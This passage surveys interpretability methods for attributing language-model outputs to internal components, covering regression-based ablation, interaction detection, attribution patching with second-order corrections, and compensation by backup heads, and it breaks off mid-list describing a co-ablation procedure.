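COAR predicts the outputs much better than single ablations do, even though its formula has no interaction terms. Still, correlations of 0.65 to 0.76 correspond to only about half of the variation in the output. The rest may come from interactions or from errors in the fitted weights, since the largest model had fewer than three ablations per weight. The fit also gets worse as the test removes more components. For ResNet-50, the correlation falls to 0.48 when the test removes 10% of the components instead of 5%.

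In the two-influence examples, if each influence is missing with probability p, the regression weight of a is p for max(a, b), because a matters only when b is missing. For ab it is 1 − p, because a matters only when b is present. At p = 0.1 the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so regression separates the two cases, while the Shapley value is 1/2 in both. Single ablation is the limit as p approaches zero, and averaging the weight over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

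A component's COAR score therefore depends on the fraction of components removed. Perfect substitutes receive low scores when this fraction is small. At 10%, both are missing in only about one run in a hundred, so the regression has little evidence about what happens when neither can compensate for the other. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also notes that COAR leaves out the relationships between components.

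Fitting a new regression for every example takes a lot of compute, so *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one shared formula that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effects of ablating parts of the input. To capture the missing interactions, *SPEX* (2025) keeps the random removals but writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of inputs. With two influences, the term for the pair is a quarter of the pairwise interaction, −0.25 for max(a, b) and +0.25 for ab, while the terms for single influences are the same in both cases. Most terms are close to zero in practice, and an algorithm from signal processing finds the large ones without listing every term.

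SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold by fitting *boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, and then extracting the interactions from the trees. Across four tasks with text and images, this method predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% more accurately than a linear formula. As the number of runs grew, the linear formula stopped improving while the trees continued to improve, which suggests that interactions, and not only a shortage of data, limit linear fits of this kind. Shapley values are meant to divide one output fairly among the inputs, not to predict other outputs. *ProxySPEX* cites an earlier finding that SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, predicts the outputs of masked inputs worse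 than guessing the average.

Boosted trees find an interaction most easily when some of the influences in it also have an effect in smaller groups. Butler and colleagues checked this on movie reviews and captioned images and found that, for the largest interactions, on average more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member were also among the largest. The condition fails if, for example, y is 1 when exactly one of a and b is present and 0 otherwise. The interaction is then −2, while both single terms and both Shapley values are zero. When Butler and colleagues applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions within a layer became more important in deeper layers, and accounting for interactions let them remove more heads than a linear formula did.

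### Every subset of twelve neurons

A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this in three small language models, using questions that require two steps. For example, the answer to one question about *The Lion King* is "Scar", but finding it requires first identifying the main character, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone. This made the first step's answer, such as "Simba", more likely than the right answer for 28 of 32 questions, while replacing 12 random neurons did so for none.

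Changing the answer rarely required the full group. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4, 7 or 8 neurons, depending on the model. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. For 17 of the 28 questions, Yavuz found two subsets that shared no neurons and each changed the answer.

The logit differences show little of this apparent redundancy. In the typical question, the rescaled sum of single-neuron effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted above the threshold, which Yavuz set high enough to exclude numerical noise. When effects nearly add up, a group whose total effect is more than twice the model's margin can often be split into two parts whose effects each exceed the margin. Separate subsets should then be less common when the margin is large. Yavuz found them for 13 of 15 questions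 with a margin below 4 logits but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin, although he chose this dividing line after seeing some of the results. Whether influences appear redundant can therefore depend on the output metric.

The model keeps the answer "Scar" only if both subsets keep their values, as in y = ab, so the subsets also aren't two independent sources of "Scar". Changing either subset is enough to produce "Simba".

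The small number of interactions may partly reflect how Yavuz selected the neurons. Yavuz chose six for having the largest measured individual effects and six using a gradient estimate of those effects. Perfect substitutes have no measured effect individually, so this selection could easily miss them. Additivity also doesn't show that neurons carry information about the question. In a separate test on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27% and their effects added up almost perfectly, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing.

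### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers call the problem of the maximum *overdetermination*, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this idea to research on neural networks, which mostly relies on the counterfactual theory of causation associated with David Lewis. In the theory's simplest form, something is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's. By this test, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

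*Pre-emption* is a variant in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. Without Suzy's rock, the bottle would still break, because Billy's would hit it. Mueller's examples in language models are backup components that become active only when others are removed. He says that single ablations would find the active cause but not the backup, which is true only if the backup is incomplete. If the backup compensated fully, ablating either component alone would leave the output unchanged, so single ablations would find neither.

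Removals alone can't distinguish complete pre-emption, where one influence produces the output and prevents the other from doing so, from overdetermination, because both give the same output for every combination of removals. An investigator who can hold internal values fixed can distinguish them by measuring the direct response. In the pre-emption case y = a + b(1 − a), with a = b = 1, the second term is zero. Removing a while holding that term at zero lowers y to 0, which shows that a was producing the output. In the overdetermination case y = max(a, b), removing a while holding b at 1 leaves y unchanged.

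Mueller argues that missing even a few causes may matter, despite the number of components to search, because models may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. A stronger objection is that networks are continuous, so a component that overlaps with another will usually still have some measurable effect. Mueller accepts that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but the effect may be very small if the output is close to its maximum, and researchers often treat effects below a threshold as zero. He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components more often add up. Yavuz's measurements are consistent with this concession, subject to the reservation about how he selected the neurons.

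Other theories of causation don't easily solve the problem. One defines a cause by the transfer of a conserved quantity, such as momentum in a collision, but Mueller sees no obvious equivalent in a transformer. He recommends keeping the counterfactual theory, since interventions on networks are easy, and using more kinds of intervention, such as activating a component when it is inactive as well as ablating it when it is active. Investigators could also search over sets of components, adding one at a time. For max(a, b), removing the first influence from the intact model doesn't change the output, but restoring one influence to a model with neither does. For ab, the first removal changes the output and the first restoration doesn't.

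*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats overdetermination as a statistical problem in which several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well, and proposes more targeted interventions to resolve it. If an investigator compares only the intact model with one that lacks both influences, then y = a, y = b, y = ab and y = max(a, b) all predict a fall from 1 to 0. Removing each influence separately distinguishes all four.

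Even when an investigator knows the output for every combination of influences, there may be no single answer to which one drove it. For max(a, b), either influence would have been sufficient and neither was necessary, so further experiments can't rank them. When a language model answers "Paris" and both the document and its stored knowledge would have produced that answer alone, it is accurate to attribute the answer to both and describe them as substitutes.

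## The linearity assumption

Linearity means that each response is proportional to the size of its perturbation and that the effects of different influences add up. Either condition can hold without the other. In y = ab, halving the change in a halves the change in y if b is held fixed, but the effects of changing a and b together don't add up. In y = a² + b², the effects do add up, but halving the change in a doesn't generally halve the change in y.

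Attribution patching relies on proportional responses for every component of a model at once, so comparing its estimates with the results of real patches directly tests how proportional those responses are.

### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Suppose a component has the value a on the present input and a + δ on the contrasting input. Write M for the output metric as a function of this value, with everything else about the input fixed. Activation patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a), so a fall in the output counts as negative. Attribution patching takes the slope at a and extends it over the whole change:

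estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

One backward pass and a forward pass on each input are enough to estimate every patch in the model. Taylor's theorem gives the part that the estimate leaves out:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The *Hessian* H, the table of second derivatives of M, describes how the slopes change as the component's values change. The product δᵀHδ is a single number, the curvature in the direction of the patch. Φ contains all higher-order terms. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, Φ is no larger than L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.

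If M(a) = a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 0, the slope at 1 is 2, so the linear estimate is −2, while the real change is −1. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = +1, and adding it gives the exact change. For a patch from 0 to 1, the slope at the starting point is zero, so the linear estimate is zero although the output rises by 1. Noising and denoising can therefore receive very different estimates for the same pair of values.

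Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use the second-order term both to correct the estimate and to judge whether it is trustworthy. Their *reliability score* is

|δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|)

which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. In the example from 1 to 0 it is 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5. The estimate of −2 is nonetheless twice the real effect, so a score of 0.5 can go with an error of 100% when the error is measured against the truth.

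Calculating the correction doesn't require the full Hessian. The investigator multiplies the slopes by δ, differentiates the product to get Hδ, and multiplies that by δ. Adding the correction raised the time per prompt for Pythia-410M from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

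Four simple functions show what the score and the corrections can and can't do:

| Output metric | Change in a | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps | Real change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 1 to 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| a⁵ | 1 to 0 | −5 | +5 | −0.85 | −1 | 2 |
| Probability, with a as the logit difference | 10 to 0 | −0.0005 | −0.003 | −0.45 | −0.50 | 5 |
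| max(a, 0) | 1 to −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.2 | −1 | 0 |

For a⁵, one correction overshoots so far that the estimate has the wrong sign. For the probability, the slope and curvature are both nearly zero at the start, so one correction recovers almost none of the change. In both cases, five steps remove most of the error, and the high scores indicate that the linear estimate is poor. The last row is more worrying because the estimate is twice the real change, yet the score is zero. A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, and no derivative taken at a = 1 can detect a kink at 0. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume a smooth function, and the language models they tested use smooth variants of ReLU.

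### Tests on five model families

Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real activation patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks:

- **Names:** the two-name task of Wang and colleagues, with the names swapped in the contrasting input.
- **Years:** sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which a model should continue with a later year.
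- **Facts:** unfinished factual statements.

For years and facts, the contrasting input had a random token in one fixed position. The output metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. The table gives each method's average absolute error on the five attention heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of the real effects. Integrated gradients, in the last column, used ten steps for each head.

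| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.53 | 9.07 | 6.58 | 6.63 |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Years | GPT-2 small | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
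| Years | Pythia-410M | 35.68 | 25.55 | 21.47 | 24.62 |
| Years | Gemma-2-2B | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Years | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 | – |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57 | 35.79 | 32.06 | 31.95 |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – |

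On names, GPT-2 small behaves as the theory predicts, and five steps remove most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the changes are so large that a single correction more than doubles the error, much as it does for a⁵.

Zhang and Wang claim that one correction reduces this error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but the median reduction across the fourteen rows of their table is about 26%, and only Gemma-2-2B on years reaches 72%. Even that row is doubtful. They leave its last two entries blank because Gemma splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens and the task needs a single one, but they don't explain why the same problem doesn't affect the first two.

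The figures of 72% to 90% match a different measurement in the paper's appendix, the median error over all heads. By that measure, one correction lowers the error from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. So attribution patching is already quite accurate for a typical head, and the correction makes it nearly exact. For the few heads with the largest effects, which are the ones an investigator is looking for, the correction removes a much smaller share of the error.

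The error across all heads and the error for the top five heads can move in opposite directions. GIM, an earlier method that changes how gradients pass through the softmax in attention, lowered the error across all heads by 41% in a test on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. But it increased the error for the top five heads in 12 of 13 settings.

The results on facts are harder to explain, because no method removes much of the error. Integrated gradients for a single head and the multi-step correction should both converge to the exact result of activation patching as the number of steps grows, but in Pythia-410M both still have an error of about 64% on facts. On names in the same model, the error of integrated gradients was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35, so adding steps didn't help. Either the output changes too abruptly for 35 steps to approximate, or the estimates differ from the reference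 results for some reason other than curvature. Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients as the upper limit on accuracy and don't explain why its error levels off so far from zero. We therefore can't determine from the table how much of the error on facts comes from nonlinearity.

### Using the reliability score

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. They counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. Flagging estimates with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. Out of every 100 estimates, this threshold would flag 40, including about 14 bad ones, and miss about 2 bad ones. The score is a reasonable way to decide which estimates to check, but a flag alone is weak evidence that an estimate is wrong.

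The score can catch heads that attribution patching underestimates, such as head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small. On the two-name task, patching this head has a real effect of 0.765, which ranks seventh among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so an investigator who followed up only the top 20 would miss it. The corrected estimate is 0.404, which ranks 12th. The head's score of 1.32 flags it clearly but still understates the error, which is 3.4 times the original estimate.

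Zhang and Wang recommend estimating all effects with attribution patching, flagging the doubtful ones with the score, and correcting only those. On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, they report that this achieves 97% of the benefit of correcting everything with 28% of the compute. But the score's numerator is twice the size of the single-step correction, so calculating the score for every component already does the computation needed for every single-step correction. Selecting components saves compute only if the next step is more demanding, such as a five-step correction or a real patch.

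### Local and downstream curvature

The paper's main theoretical claim is that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. For a neuron, let z be the value before its activation function f, and let F be the rest of the network, so that M = F(f(z)). The chain rule gives

d²M/dz² = F′(f(z)) f″(z) + F″(f(z)) f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own curvature and the second from the curvature downstream. Zhang and Wang compared the total on the left with f″(z) alone. In three model families the total was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using f″(z) for the correction produced errors above 750%.

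These results show that f″(z) alone is useless as a correction, but they don't separate the two sources of error. The neuron's own term is f″(z) multiplied by F′, the slope of the rest of the network. Without F′, f″(z) describes the curvature of the neuron's output, not that of the output metric.

Another comparison in the same paper does separate them, by patching a neuron either before or after its activation function f. Replacing the function's input z with z′ has the same real effect as replacing its output f(z) with f(z′), because both leave the rest of the network in the same state. The estimates differ because only the first has to approximate f. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for patches before the activation function and 6.2% after it. In Pythia-410M, it was 35.2% before and 4.3% after.

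Most of the error for MLP neurons therefore seems to arise at the activation function itself, contrary to the paper's claim. Results for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M support this. When the output metric is a raw logit, little more than a final normalization and a linear map lies downstream of these neurons, yet the error for patches before the activation function is still 33.3%. With log-probability as the metric, it rises to 40.9%. No activation function lies between an attention head's output and the residual stream, so for heads the curvature must be downstream. For neurons, patching after the activation function removes this source of error without extra computation.

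### Removing layer normalization

Layer normalization is an obvious possible cause of the downstream error. It divides the residual stream by its own standard deviation, which largely cancels a patch that only scales the stream up or down. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, called layer normalization "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this reason.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization from GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation it divides by with a fixed number. They did this one normalization layer at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. The resulting GPT-2 small predicts text slightly worse than a control model with the same amount of extra training (a loss of 3.08 compared with 3.01).

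They then compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts from the two-name task. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching's estimates are known to be poor. Removing normalization didn't make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement over the control, where a positive number would mean a smaller error, was −0.026 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

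Removing normalization did fix another approximation. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on the logits by treating the final normalization as a constant. In the original GPT-2 small, the errors of this estimate averaged 49% of the size of the true effects, while without normalization the estimate is exact. So normalization does cause errors in the last step of the calculation, but the errors of attribution patching over the whole network must have other sources, such as the softmax in attention. This result comes from one small model on one task, and the other layers may have become more nonlinear as they adapted to the removal.

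### Integrated gradients as an effective slope

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the starting point with the average slope along the way:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) dt

The integral gives an effective linear response, the constant slope that would have produced the same change. When a falls from 1 to 0, the slope of a² falls evenly from 2 to 0, so the effective slope is 1 and the predicted change is −1, which is exact. The effective slope depends on the change. It is 3 when a goes from 1 to 2, and 0 when a goes from 1 to −1. Integrated gradients can therefore account for a response that has occurred, but it doesn't predict the response to a different perturbation.

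*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a three-layer network that imitates the retina. Neuroscientists usually describe a visual cell by its receptive field, which in this model is the slope of the cell's response at a blank stimulus. That slope predicts responses only approximately when the network is nonlinear. The paper instead writes the response as an exact sum over hidden units, each contributing its activity times an effective weight that depends on the stimulus.

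They applied the method to a known effect in which a retinal cell sees a regular series of flashes and fires a burst when one is missing. The network's first layer has 10,368 units in eight channels. Because the flashes fill the whole field of view, all units in a channel have the same activity, so their weights can be summed, leaving eight contributions. A reduced model with three of these channels reproduced the burst. It also reproduced how the burst's timing shifts with the flash rate, which an earlier two-pathway model had not fully done.

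Measuring the separate effect of each attention head in a language model requires a separate path for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per path require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. Moving all heads together takes only ten passes, but the scores then include a share of every interaction between heads.

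The same problem may affect the second-order corrections for large models. Zhang and Wang explain that their method runs on Llama-3.1-8B because a single calculation along the changes in all components yields every correction. For y = ab, with a and b each moving from 1 to 0, the separate first-order estimates of −1 are exact, but a joint calculation would include the interaction between a and b, adding ½ to each estimate and making it −½. The paper's description of the joint calculation includes no step that removes such interactions. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) make the interactions in a related calculation cancel on average by giving each component's change a random sign and averaging over several draws.

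### Components that attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP* in 2024 to correct for two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component a score near zero.

The first is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position. A small change to a query or key then hardly alters the attention weights, although a full patch may move the attention elsewhere. AtP* therefore recalculates the weights exactly after each query or key patch, and uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of the new weights on the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

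A component can also get a low score because its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the real value. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, which takes one backward pass per layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, so the average is no longer close to zero. This makes the component harder to overlook, but the average has no sign and doesn't estimate the real effect.

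Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons whose ranks improved most in one example. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect if a large indirect effect was cancelling it. The third had no direct effect, so this explanation can't apply to it, although two indirect effects might have cancelled each other. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of low-ranked components and use the results to put a statistical limit on the size of any effect they have missed.

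AtP* partly fixed the problem. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version and tested it on 20 prompts with Pythia-410M. It lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, compared with 1.0% for the second-order correction. It made little difference for neurons patched before the activation function (35.2% to 33.8%), as expected, since the recalculation applies only to attention.

### Correction from a few exact measurements

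Another way to deal with nonlinearity is to measure some of attribution patching's errors and use them to predict the rest, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang do with their method, Guided-AP. This relies on the errors having a pattern. In GPT-2, for example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and when attribution patching misjudged a component on some prompts, it tended to misjudge it in the same direction on others.

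On a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate all effects with attribution patching and sort the components into eight groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch a few components from each group and record the errors of their estimates.
3. Add the median of these errors to every estimate that remains unmeasured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates, and use the measured values for those.

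Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons with 256 real patches per layer (a layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons). As a baseline, they spent the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates and made no correction. With the correction, the average error was lower than the baseline's by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, depending on the task, and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample in step 2 has to be representative. When they instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings.

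The correction reduces errors that were already small. With it, the summed error in Gemma-2-9B was about 1% of the summed effects, and both methods identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly. The correction is more useful for measuring the many small effects than for finding the most important neuron.

An investigator who has many prompts from the same task can calculate each component's average error on a few of them and use it to correct the component's average effect on the others. The correction helps if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. On factual statements, it reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models, and it needed no real patches on the new prompts.

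On the two-name task in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and a head's error on those prompts may differ from its average error. They project that the correction must be used on 500 to 2,700 prompts before it takes less compute than patching the largest estimates, so it is of little use for explaining a single output.

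### Testing a response directly

An investigator can test proportionality without derivatives by applying the same perturbation at several sizes and in both directions. Replace the component's value a with a + tδ for several values of t, where t = 1 is the full patch, and divide each change in the output by t. If the response is proportional, the result is the same every time. For M(a) = a², with a = 1 and δ = −1:

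| t | New value of a | Change in output | Change divided by t |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| −½ | 1.5 | 1.25 | −2.5 |
| ½ | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last column varies by a factor of three, so no single slope describes this response. The two full-size runs also give the terms of the Taylor formula. Half the difference between their responses is (−1 − 3)/2 = −2, the first-order estimate, and half their sum is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, the second-order correction. If the function isn't quadratic, these numbers also include higher-order terms.

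Testing changes in only one direction can miss a failure of linearity. If M is the absolute value of a and a starts at 0, every positive change gives a slope of 1, and only a negative change reveals the kink. The test also has to include the full patch. If M is max(a, 0) and a starts at 1, the response is linear until a has fallen by 1 and flat after that.

Small perturbations are more practical in neural networks than in biology, where measurement noise often hides their effects. Repeated runs of a network on the same input differ very little, so the main limit is rounding error. Negative values of t need more caution because they may put the model in a state that never occurs on real inputs. A strange response there is a reason not to extrapolate in that direction, but it doesn't invalidate the measured effect of the full patch.

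Four runs per component are too many for a whole model but practical for the top-ranked components. The investigator should also test a random sample of the rest, because saturated components have low estimates and would otherwise never be checked. If the slopes vary enough to change the order of the influences, the ranking should use the measured effects of full patches.

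## Compensation by other components

Suppose one attention head adds 1.0 to the output metric and a later head adds nothing. When an investigator removes the first head, the later head starts adding 0.7, so the metric falls by only 0.3. If the investigator instead holds the later head at its original value, the metric falls by 1.0. The fall of 0.3 measures the effect of deleting the first head from the model, while the fall of 1.0 measures that head's contribution to the original output, to which the later head added nothing.

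The gap between the two numbers is the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate it by subtracting the direct response from the total response, counting falls as negative:

−0.3 − (−1.0) = 0.7

The same numbers can arise if the later head was opposing the first one all along:

| | Later head takes over | Later head was opposing |
|---|---|---|
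| First head, intact model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later head, intact model | 0 | −0.7 |
| Output, intact model | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Later head after the removal | 0.7 | 0 |
| Output after the removal | 0.7 | 0 |
| Fall in output | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall with the later head held fixed | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the right-hand column, the later head subtracts 0.7 only while the first head is present, so when the first head is removed, no other component compensates and the output falls to zero. The fall of 0.3 is the first head's net effect, including the opposition it causes, and the fall of 1.0 excludes that opposition. Both falls are the same in the left-hand column, so an investigator can tell the two cases apart only by also measuring the later head's contribution in the intact model.

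### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across compensation in GPT-2 small when they removed the name movers, the three heads that copy the right name to the output. The model still gave the right name the higher probability because other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more. They suspected that this was a side effect of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

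McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the leading token's score also lowered it less, so both columns of the table match effects seen in a real network. For replacements in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

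Rushing and Nanda extended the study of compensation to single attention heads and ordinary text. Compensation was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation. On some tokens, compensation exceeded the head's lost contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the compensation came from the final normalization, not from changes in any head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, and because the normalization divides by the stream's size, it scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit becomes (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's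 direct effect.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation has a single explanation. They think later components already respond to the earlier one in the intact model, in proportion to its value, and that ablation only changes that value rather than setting off a reaction. Removing the earlier component shows the response at only one point, which can't test this explanation, so they changed its value by different amounts.

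They asked models to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact, for example with "Tokyo" in place of "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France. The output metric was the score for the correct verdict minus the score for the wrong one. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the output metric by 53% to 57%.

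Let a be a core neuron's value on the present statement and a′ its value on the partner. Write m for the midpoint of the two and h for half their difference, (a − a′)/2. Any replacement value v then corresponds to a dose

λ = (v − m)/h

At a dose of 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0 it is halfway between the two values and no longer distinguishes the statements. At −1 it has the partner's value, as in activation patching. Zero, mean and resample ablation all become points on this scale, but the investigator doesn't choose which points. Suppose the average over the dataset is 2.5:

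| Replacement | Dose if the pair's values are 4 and 0 | Dose if they are 2.2 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −10 |
| Average, 2.5 | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| Resampled value of 4 | +1 | +10 |
| Resampled value of 0 | −1 | −10 |

In the real models, mean ablation gave doses as far from zero as 5.1. Resampling from an equal mix of true and false statements tends to give a dose near +1 or −1, depending on which kind the value comes from. A later component with a perfectly steady response would seem to compensate strongly on some draws and not at all on others. This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this explanation on ordinary text.

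To measure how a later unit responds, they use a nested intervention:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose, let the rest of the model react, and record the output metric.
2. Run the partner statement with its core at the same dose, which puts it equally far from the midpoint on the other side, and save the later unit's value.
3. Repeat the first run with the later unit set to the saved value.
4. Subtract the second output metric from the first. The difference is the unit's contribution to the correct verdict at that dose.

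Both output metrics come from a model with the same altered core, so the core's own effect cancels. Ahmad and colleagues find that the contribution E follows a straight line between doses of −1 and 1:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes from sources other than the core, and the slope γ is its response to the core. A unit with a negative slope is called a *counterweight*, because it contributes less to the verdict as the core contributes more. A unit with a positive slope is called a *relay*.

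The units were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. This ratio describes the chosen units, not the models as a whole. Each slope came from a line fitted to the unit's responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1. The lines predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the unit's response range.

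The fitted lines for one counterweight in each model show what happens to its contribution (averaged over true and false statements):

| Model | Intact, dose 1 | Neutral, dose 0 | Partner's value, dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
| Qwen | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |

At the neutral dose, all four neurons still oppose the correct verdict, but less than before. They compensate in the same way as the later head in the right-hand column of the first table. Where Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling by the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The difference may come from the type of intervention, since replacing one ordinary value with another does not necessarily shrink the residual stream.

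Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two-name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The slopes of the seven heads they label backups add up to only −0.32. One of the three heads that did not follow the law had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they included the suppressing head in the core.

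The evidence for a proportional response is good, but the evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. Ahmad and colleagues report that a quadratic curve fits the held-out doses much better, although it hardly changes the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off. The fits also use averages over hundreds of statement pairs, and an average can be smooth even if the response to each pair isn't. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

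### Finding backups by removing the main circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from the picture that Ahmad and colleagues reject, in which removing a main component activates a dormant backup. Its method ranks components by how much more they matter after the removal. The investigator supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then takes these steps:

1. Run the intact model and save the logits.
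2. Remove each other head on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Remove the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. With the primary set still missing, remove each other head again and record the change from the new logits.
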